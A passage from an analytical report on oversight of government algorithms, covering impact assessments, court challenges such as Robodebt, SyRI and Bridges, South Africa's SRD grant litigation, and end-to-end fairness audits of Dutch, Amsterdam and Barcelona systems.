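Green's 2022 finding therefore still holds for all three. The American procedure comes closest to a joint test, because officials usually make the decisions in an existing process. To compare that process properly with the new one, an agency would have to find out how they decide with and without the algorithm. But OMB accepts a "qualitative analysis" in place of measurements. If a vendor will not share its model, the agency may test it by sending it queries and checking the outputs, which involves no caseworkers. OMB also suggests watching people use the system, but only as one possible way of collecting feedback.

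### Paperwork, delay and flawed human decisions

Critics fear that impact assessments turn into form-filling, and Canada's early experience gives this fear some support. Its rules applied to tools introduced after April 2020, but only two had been through the required assessment when The Logic, a Canadian business news site, looked into the matter for its article *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that departments often left early assessments to their IT staff, who may know little about law or social effects. It also reports that quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in, notably at the immigration department, whose systems account for nearly half of the published assessments.

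A form can also miss the most important facts even when people complete it honestly. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, a public list separate from the impact assessments. The entries described the technology but included little about the discretion and training that staff need to use it. The paper warns that such disclosure could become "a performative compliance exercise". An assessment would be harder to complete with reassuring phrases if the agency had to include the results of a joint test, showing how many errors its officials made with and without the algorithm.

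Small agencies may not have the staff for such tests. Several agencies that use the same product could share the laboratory work, or a national body could do it for them. But officials' responses also depend on local conditions, so each agency would still have to monitor its own staff. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses, which reduces the burden. An agency that lacks the resources to test or monitor a high-stakes algorithm probably also lacks the resources to supervise it.

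Delaying an algorithm that works causes harm. If the Colorado score reduced injuries to children, as the trial suggests, a year of paperwork would have put more children in hospital. But nobody knew this before the trial, and the county could have adopted a harmful tool just as quickly. A randomised trial is a reasonable compromise because some people can benefit from the algorithm while the agency learns whether it works.

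Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai raise a more basic objection in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022). They argue that human decision-making also follows procedures, with well-known faults such as bias, fatigue and inconsistency. An agency should therefore compare an algorithm's performance with that of the people who decide now, not with that of an ideal official. By this reasoning, rejecting an algorithm for a 10 per cent error rate would be a mistake if staff get 20 per cent of cases wrong.

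Green would agree about the comparison, since his joint tests measure whether an algorithm improves human decisions. He disagrees with Coglianese and Lai about what to do when the evidence is missing or unclear. In most cases his default is to leave the decision to people, while they think the human process deserves no such advantage. One practical reason to side with Green on high-stakes decisions is that a fault in shared software can affect every claimant at once, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people whose files he handles. An agency may also find it hard to return to human decisions after it has cut staff or let their skills decline. But Green's default would be unfair to claimants if nobody examined the officials' record, so an agency should have to measure its existing error rate whether or not it wants an algorithm.

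The comparison should also include a third option, since Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. The hypothetical benefits agency could show caseworkers the payslips beside the income data and tell claimants which month is in question. It should test those changes against the model, because they might prevent more wrongful suspensions at a lower cost.

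## Legal review before use and in court

An algorithm can do well in every technical test and still be unlawful, because those tests measure how often its results are right, not whether a public body may decide in this way at all. That depends on the terms of the statute, who holds the power to decide, whether the people affected can put their side, and how far the decision intrudes on their rights. Government lawyers can examine these points before an agency uses the software. Afterwards the courts examine them, usually in judicial review, where a judge decides whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available.

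### A method the statute does not allow

Australia's Robodebt scheme sought to recover overpaid benefits using a calculation that had no basis in law. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. The system spread these totals evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one. Justice Murphy, who heard the class action against the scheme, described this income as "notional as distinct from actual".

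Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady income, but people who claim benefits often move in and out of work.

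Under Australian law, a benefit payment becomes a debt if the person was not entitled to it. In court submissions, Victoria Legal Aid argued that averaging could not show this, because income over a financial year was not relevant under the statute. In November 2019, in a case brought by benefit recipient Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In the later class action, the court declared that debt decisions relying solely on averaged tax data were invalid, subject to certain conditions, according to a summary by the barristers' group Level 27 Chambers.

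Having an official check the system's division would not have made the result lawful. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, was therefore only partly right to take the main lesson of the official inquiry to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". The division contained no error to find, and an official who did it by hand would have acted just as unlawfully. To learn what the woman earned each fortnight, the official would have needed her payslips, which would have made the average unnecessary. Staff had often collected such evidence before 2015, but the scheme left recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier.

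### Who holds the power

Statutes usually give a power to a particular person, such as a minister or the head of a department, who can pass it on only as far as the law allows. Australian social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Robodebt was still unlawful, because this permission did not cover averaging people's income.

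A computer's output may have no legal force unless a statute provides it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter indicating that one lump sum would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, since no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. The third thought that the legal concept of a decision must adapt to automation. The majority's reasoning protects agencies from their software's mistakes, but it leaves people unsure whether they can rely on an official letter.

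### Notice, reasons and a hearing

A person can get an error corrected only if she learns about it and someone will listen to her. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with very little income, shows how a system's design can prevent correction.

Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. Software looks for each applicant in government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks how much money has entered the applicant's bank account that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is ineligible. The bank check does not consider what a deposit was for, so if a woman's brother sent her R700 for a funeral, the software would count it as income. She could appeal, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that was not in her application, and the online form had no place for an explanation.

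The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025. He accepted that the state may guard against fraud and let it keep asking applicants where they get money. But he found it unreasonable to make poor people apply online when many have no smartphone or internet access and applicants for other grants can get help at an office.

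Twala also struck down both automated checks. The parties agreed that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly, yet the government expected applicants to get the records corrected. He held that the bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports. During the case, the government conceded that its appeal process was too narrow.

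The Minister of Social Development makes the rules for the grant, and the Minister of Finance must agree to them. Twala held that this agreement concerned the budget and did not entitle the Minister of Finance to dictate eligibility rules that would cut the number of recipients. He concluded that the government was using the checks to save money by excluding people who qualified.

The size of the problem is uncertain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the regulations changed in April 2022, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall does not measure the software's errors. The claimants cited a 2021 report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35 per cent, an estimate based on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs rather than a check of individual cases. According to *SRD grant battle reaches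 Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), they cited a database error rate of 33 per cent in the court appeal and said that the government rejects 99 per cent of applicants' appeals. That high rejection rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were nearly all correct, because applicants may not submit new evidence when they appeal.

The case is not over, because the government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard its arguments on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the state's lawyer said about 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He admitted that outdated data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. The judges repeatedly asked whether the system treated vulnerable applicants unfairly.

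Three months later the court had still not given judgment. In *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), the social development department says it cannot finalise a permanent replacement for the grant until the court rules. About eight million people receive the grant.

Twala did not order officials to decide every application, which weakens the paralysis argument. Under the order, people could apply at an office if they needed to, and a person would have to hear new evidence only from those who appealed. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the judgment as a call for monitoring and notes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

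### Privacy and equality

A decision that a statute permits may still violate a fundamental right. In most of Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with private life only if the law authorizes it clearly enough, the purpose is legitimate, and the interference is proportionate, meaning no greater than the purpose justifies.

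The District Court of The Hague applied this test to SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, in February 2020. Dutch law allowed public bodies to combine 17 kinds of data, including records of work, taxes, debts, housing and benefits, to find people who might be committing fraud. The software produced a list of people worth investigating. The authorities used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not have to tell people that it had flagged them. A group of civil society organisations sued the state.

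The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that new technology could serve it. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. Without this information, neither the court nor the people the model flagged could check how it worked. The court also could not rule out that the choice of neighbourhoods led to discrimination. It held that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The state did not appeal.

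The judges reached this result without finding that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and they did not decide whether it made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency that keeps its model secret therefore risks losing in court even if the model is accurate. The judges did not specify how much the state would have had to disclose, so the ruling is less useful to a government lawyer assessing whether a more open system would be lawful.

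In the British case *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the law left police officers too much freedom in using live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used it about 50 times since 2017, scanning people in public places and comparing their faces with those on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff, won on three of his five grounds. No sufficiently clear rules determined whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not in accordance with the law. The force's data protection impact assessment was defective because it assumed that there was no such interference. The force had also failed in its duty to consider equality.

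Discretion thus counted against the police, whereas in *State v. Loomis* a judge's discretion made a risk score acceptable. The rulings concern discretion at different stages, since officers in Wales chose whom to search for and the judge in Wisconsin decided what to do with a score. A lawyer reviewing a system needs to check both stages, because an official who can depart from the software's results may still have too much freedom in choosing whom the software examines.

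### The duty to find out about the tool

British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that this required the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether the facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Although nobody had proved that it was, the force was at fault because it had never tried to check, either itself or through an independent test.

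The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The judges found this understandable but held that the duty belonged to the police and that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse them from it.

The force also argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this review as a substitute for inquiry. It reasoned that the duty concerns the process of considering equality, which a later check of individual matches cannot replace, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. This is one of the clearest judicial statements that human oversight does not excuse a public body from examining its software.

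English law has a more general duty to inquire, which comes from a dispute about schools. In 1976 the Secretary of State for Education ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to turn selective grammar schools into comprehensives. The council wanted to keep selecting pupils, but the minister doubted that it could do so in the time available, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. As Huq recounts, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

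Samiul Huq argued in December 2026 that this *Tameside* duty extends to AI tools. When an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the individual case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme did not use AI, but it illustrates why suitability and reliability both matter. Its calculation was reliable as arithmetic but unsuitable for a law that assessed income fortnightly.

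If courts accept the argument, it will partly fill the gap that Britain's Article 22C leaves when an official is meaningfully involved. An agency would then be unable to avoid questions about its software by adding a capable reviewer.

The duty is limited, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority itself decides what to investigate and how thoroughly. An authority does not breach the duty just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if the missing facts were so important that no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information.

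The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests stricter review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about it. Under Huq's approach, judges would not need a new test, but agencies would find it hard to predict how much inquiry is enough.

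The hypothetical benefits agency shows how easily an authority might satisfy the courts. Suppose it had tested its model against past fraud cases and got good results. The test would be misleading because those records are biased. A statistician would object, but a judge could well find that a reasonable agency might have trusted the test. The claimant would have a much stronger case if the agency had tested nothing, or if its own staff had warned that the records were biased.

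### Review before use and review in court

Legal review before use costs less and can prevent harm, but no opposing party can insist on an answer. Robodebt had such a review. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* recounts that the government department responsible for social security policy obtained legal advice in 2014 that the law did not support averaging. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 nevertheless said that no new legislation was necessary. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the official inquiry found the scheme had been known to be inconsistent with the law from the start.

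The inquiry sought to make legal advice harder to hide. According to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), it recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include the underlying legal advice, and contain standard statements about legal risk. Ministers could still ignore the advice, but they could no longer say they hadn't been shown it.

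Courts are independent and can force a government to explain itself in public, but they act late. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government conceded that it was unlawful. Recipients had won earlier cases before a tribunal, where members repeatedly rejected averaging, as Schneider reports. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the government could cancel that debt and keep pursuing the others. When Madeleine Masterton brought the first Federal Court challenge in 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide, and a ruling came only in a second claimant's case.

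Few people have a reason to sue. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government eventually repaid more than A$751 million in unlawful debts to about 400,000 people, or roughly A$1,900 each. A lawsuit would usually have cost far more. A class action spreads the cost, and some countries allow organisations to sue on behalf of the public, as in the South African and Dutch cases. In England, a person who seeks judicial review must normally act within three months and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Bridges had the support of the human rights organisation Liberty.

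To challenge a system in court, people must also know that it is being used. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. It describes the law as patchy and warns that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress. Review before use helps because it does not depend on anyone discovering the system.

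If the contract with the vendor allows it, government lawyers can also question the designers and read the code, while claimants depend on what the agency discloses. A court can rule against a government that withholds an explanation, as the Dutch judges did. But claimants may settle without evidence the government holds. In the Robodebt class action, they agreed in 2020 to A$112 million in compensation, on top of the repaid debts. A Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, later uncovered much more about what officials had known.

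The claimants then returned to court and alleged misfeasance in public office, claiming that officials had knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records that the original settlement was set aside because of the new evidence and that the parties reached a new one. The government had agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The judgment came almost eleven years after the scheme began.

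The remedies differ too. A lawyer who finds a fault at the design stage can propose another method. A judge can declare a system unlawful, cancel a decision, or order the authority to decide again, but will seldom redesign the process. Twala went unusually far by editing the regulations. He added "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule about online applications, and deleted "not" from another rule so that people could submit new evidence on appeal. But he did not replace the two automated checks. If his order stands, the regulations will leave SASSA with applicants' declarations and a questionnaire until the government devises something better. His order also gave the minister four months to produce a plan for raising the grant, because he thought a court should not set the amount.

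Litigation can improve a system before any judgment, because a government that must defend its rules has to examine them. By the time of the South African hearing, the government had already begun piloting an alternative to online applications. On appeal, its lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks in SASSA offices. The lawsuit may have prompted these changes, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Australia's reforms after Robodebt

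One of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people affected would have a clear way to seek review, departments' websites would explain in plain language how automated decisions work, and agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The Royal Commission also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

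The government accepted the recommendation for a framework in November 2023, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on it. The Attorney-General will now lead the regulation of automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

A narrower change will come sooner, on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act that parliament passed in 2024 take effect. Organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, will have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This also applies when software does something substantially and directly related to making a decision, so an official's signature does not necessarily exempt the organisation. But a person will not learn from a general privacy policy that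 software helped to decide her claim, and such a policy would not have revealed that averaging was unlawful.

Terry Carney, who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, assesses the wider reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney). He argues that they protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, though this is untested. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes. Robodebt promised large savings, which gave the government a reason not to look closely at the scheme's legal basis. A new framework could make an unlawful scheme easier to detect, but it would not remove this incentive.

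### Lawful systems that work badly

Parliament can usually make an unlawful system lawful by changing the law, but the system may work no better afterwards. For example, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against Poland's job-seeker profiles, a new statute could have authorised the use of the same data without making the profiles more accurate. Similarly, South Wales Police could address much of the *Bridges* judgment by writing clearer rules for watchlists and testing the software for bias, and it has since resumed using live facial recognition. Making the surveillance lawful does little for people who object to being surveilled at all.

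Judges also tend to consider harm one person at a time. Bridges argued that the use of facial recognition was disproportionate because the cameras affected everyone who passed them. The Court of Appeal replied that the effect on him was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not count for more just because many others experience it. This reasoning makes sense for deciding whether the police violated one man's rights, but it is incomplete as a way to judge a government algorithm, because small errors in many cases can add up to serious harm.

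The law also does not generally require a tool to be useful. The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, but that does not make it unlawful to show him the score. An agency can also give notice, hear objections and write good reasons while its staff overlook half of the algorithm's mistakes. A court that reviews one of the agency's decisions may find that it met every legal requirement.

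Legal rulings can also be incomplete. Twala's judgment mentions an estimate of how many eligible people the database checks excluded, but not of how many ineligible applicants the two checks stopped. He could find the checks unreasonable without that second figure, but the government will need it to design a replacement. A new check could allow more mistaken payments or exclude a different group of eligible people.

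## Technical audits of the software and the whole decision process

A technical audit can supply facts like the one missing from the South African judgment, the number of ineligible applicants the two checks stopped. Auditors test a system's data, outputs or results against stated criteria. Some examine only the software. An end-to-end audit follows cases through every human and automated stage to the outcome, so it can also detect harm caused by what officials do with the software's results.

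### How an audit proceeds

An investigation of checks on Dutch student grants illustrates the steps. DUO, the agency that pays these grants, used a short set of fixed rules from 2012 to 2023 to flag students who claimed the grant for living away from home but might still live with their parents. The rules gave higher risk scores to students who were young, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. After press reports that the checks fell heavily on students with a migration background, DUO commissioned an outside investigation. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias") presents the main results.

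The auditors first limited the scope to whether students with a migration background fared differently at any stage. They did not examine how staff came to select these students more often. They then mapped the stages: the risk score, an employee's choice of whom to check, the home visit, DUO's finding and any objection by the student.

The auditors' main obstacle was that they had no record of each student's origin. Statistics Netherlands solved this by supplying totals for groups of students instead of information about individuals. The auditors called a stage biased if it significantly changed a group's share compared with its share of all grant recipients, whether or not anyone intended this. They tested each stage against this criterion and published their findings.

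The last step is correction. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Compensation helps the students, but DUO cannot know which of its instructions to rewrite unless someone investigates the cause, which the auditors left out of their scope.

Many auditors have no statistics office to help them, so Holstege and colleagues tried a method that needs no data on ethnicity. Their program grouped 214,599 students into clusters by course, age and distance from their parents to find clusters with unusual scores. In one cluster, the rules had rated half the students as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. The researchers then used the official totals to estimate that 41 per cent of the students in that cluster had a non-European migration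 background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the others.

The tool is less powerful than this match suggests. DUO calculated its scores from the same three characteristics, so the tool was almost certain to find clusters with different scores. Without the official totals, nobody could have confirmed the link with migration. As Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself, but it can show experts where to investigate.

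### Testing the model

Auditors test a model by comparing its outputs with what actually happened, which requires a valid measure of what happened. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use predictive policing to show how a measure can be invalid. When police use a model trained on arrests to decide where to send more officers, the extra officers make more arrests in those neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. The model then looks accurate because its predictions helped produce the arrest data used to test it.

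Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city trained the model on past investigations that staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had applied it too readily to immigrants, a model that copied their judgments would still score well in any test against the same labels.

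The test cases must also resemble the cases the model will be used on. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were investigation-worthy, while the existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, 80 per cent of its flags are right, but if only 7 per cent are faulty, that share falls to 23 per cent.

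Once auditors have a valid measure and a realistic sample, they can calculate error rates for each group. The *false positive rate* is the percentage of people who were flagged by the model among those who followed the rules. If 50 of a group's 100 claimants followed the rules and the model flagged 10 of those 50, the rate is 20 per cent. To calculate this rate, auditors need to know who followed the rules, but agencies rarely have that information. In the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied, DUO had it for only 3,179 of 298,882 students, because staff had reviewed only those students.

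The *disparate impact ratio* does not require this knowledge. It is the share of one group that gets a favourable result, divided by the share of a comparison group that does. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. EU law has no equivalent threshold.

### When fairness measures conflict

A model can satisfy one measure of fairness while failing another. In this invented example, a model reviews 100 claims from each of two groups. In the first version, it uses one threshold for everyone. In the second, the agency sets a different threshold for each group so that the groups' false positive rates match.

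| | Group A, one threshold | Group B, one threshold | Group A, own threshold | Group B, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants who broke the rules | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Rule-breakers flagged | 40 | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| Share of rule-breakers missed | 20% | 20% | 36% | 10% |

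With one threshold, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but an honest person in group A is four times as likely to get one. With separate thresholds, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag in group B is more often wrong and the model misses far more rule-breakers in group A. If avoiding a flag is the favourable result, separate thresholds raise the disparate impact ratio from 0.63 to 0.85, so an auditor who used only that ratio would fail the first version and pass the second.

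The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out her result. Let *p* be the share of a group that broke the rules, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *m* the share of rule-breakers the model misses. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model is perfect.

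This conflict arose in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run tests on its behalf, found that the original model flagged 43.9 per cent of non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 25.9 per cent of Dutch applicants who did not need it. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But it was biased against Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

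The city wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly, so it chose to compare the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until this share was almost the same for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. Other gaps widened as a result. Full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse.

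Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the trade-off more exactly. If a model's scores are correct on average across the whole population, a weighted sum of the different kinds of unfairness stays fixed unless the model's accuracy changes. Other adjustments can only move unfairness from one measure to another, so an agency that wants to reduce the total has to change the model's accuracy, for example by collecting better data.

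The conflict is also smaller when the groups are similar. If 22 per cent of group A had broken the rules instead of 50, the single threshold would have given false positive rates of 5.6 and 5 per cent, a difference few people would object to. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying several measures at once. An agency should therefore look for a better model before it claims that the mathematics makes a large gap unavoidable.

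When a real conflict remains, the best measure depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended. Fraud flags are supposed to lead only to a second look, but in the hypothetical benefits agency a flag stopped a claimant's payments for eleven weeks, so equal false positive rates matter more there. An auditor who read only the software's documentation would probably choose the wrong measure.

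### Testing the process

A test of the whole decision process tracks whom the software flags, whom officials review, when they override the result, and who is harmed, and it counts the people affected at each stage. In the Dutch student-grant case, testing the whole process changed the findings considerably.

In 2014 about 22 per cent of grant recipients had a non-European migration background. The rules rated these students as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, although the rules did not mention migration. Vocational students and those living near their parents were more likely to have such a background. An audit of the model alone could have found this disparity. But employees then chose whom to check, and after that stage students with a non-European migration background were 6.2 times as likely to face a check. They were also three times as likely to get a home visit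 that found nothing wrong.

The employees' choices added to the disparity produced by the biased scores. Among students whom the rules had rated as high risk, employees selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to DUO's written instructions as a possible cause. The instructions exempted student houses from visits, and staff considered whether a student was registered with relatives. The lack of evidence of prejudice means little, however, because the auditors did not investigate how the disparity arose. They found no bias in the last stage, where DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups.

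This case also shows a weakness of the disparate impact ratio. DUO checked only about 1 per cent of recipients. About 96.7 per cent of students with a non-European background and 99.5 per cent of students of Dutch origin were not checked, which gives a reassuring ratio of 0.97. For rare but harmful decisions, auditors should instead compare how often members of each group are harmed.

Staff can also make a model's results fairer. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, concluded that Allegheny County's screening tool would have produced larger racial disparities on its own than workers did when they used it. In Colorado, a model may have made staff decisions fairer. Grimon and Mills estimate that seeing the score led social workers to investigate fewer low-risk Black children, although the estimates are imprecise.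 An auditor who tested only the model would have been too lenient on DUO and too harsh on Allegheny County, and would have missed the improvement in Colorado.

### The audit of Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a platform from a private vendor. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an end-to-end audit of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

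1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. TalentClue searches its profiles.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer receives the shortlist, holds interviews and hires.

Nobody recorded the keywords analysts used, the profiles that TalentClue left out, or the reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether analysts did so. The vendor did not disclose how its software ranks people.

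Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. By these shares, women were about 93 per cent as likely as men to be hired, well above the American benchmark of 80 per cent. The system would therefore have passed a check of final outcomes and, in Galdón-Clavell's view, an audit under New York City's Local Law 144.

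The shortlists looked different when she separated them by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women competed as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but less well for higher-paid or full-time jobs. Counting hires cannot reveal this because it treats every job as equal. If ten women and ten men find work, the counts are equal even if six of the men and only two of the women get well-paid jobs. On average, the process matched women with vacancies whose minimum salaries were €1,147 lower than those matched with men. The gap persisted in 15 of the 20 sectors, so the fact that men and women work in different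 sectors does not fully explain it.

Other groups may have fared worse. Analysts shortlisted 10.27 per cent of Spanish candidates and 5.80 per cent of candidates from other EU countries. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but do not appear in the data. The platform may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records while preparing the data.

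The final check was also weak. Employers received only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates' entries and an even smaller share of other candidates', so there were probably too few hires to detect a modest difference. The agency did not systematically collect results from employers either. The apparent equality may therefore partly reflect poor data.

### How far to trust the Barcelona findings

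The data omit candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so the audit cannot compare equally qualified men and women. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences do not explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts choose the matches. However, she refers to the salary of the role a candidate "applied to", which suggests that candidates had some choice. She accepts that the data cannot separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the pool of applicants. The agency therefore knows there is a disparity, but not whether to retrain its analysts, replace its vendor or recruit different candidates.

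Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which is nearly the whole dataset, yet it also reports that 24 per cent of records lack gender. It lists 242 non-EU candidates and reports that employers received 0.077 per cent of them, which would be less than one person. The findings for non-EU candidates are therefore unreliable, though Galdón-Clavell calls them only indicative. The same person can also appear in many entries. If the significance tests treated these entries as separate people, as standard tests do, they overstate how certain the results are.

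The 0.8 benchmark also needs care, since the ratio of 0.786 is only just below it. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues against carrying any such number from one population to another. It simulates how much disparity a process defined as fair would produce by chance and circumstance in the audited population, then checks whether the real disparity is larger. Even a clear failure does not prove that discrimination caused the disparity.

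Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit, and concludes that agencies need continuous evaluation, which outside firms could help provide. Eticas has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the EU funded the work, and the paper describes its limitations openly. An audit with these data could at most justify an investigation, and the pattern across salaries and working hours is large enough to do so.

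### Auditing the reviewers

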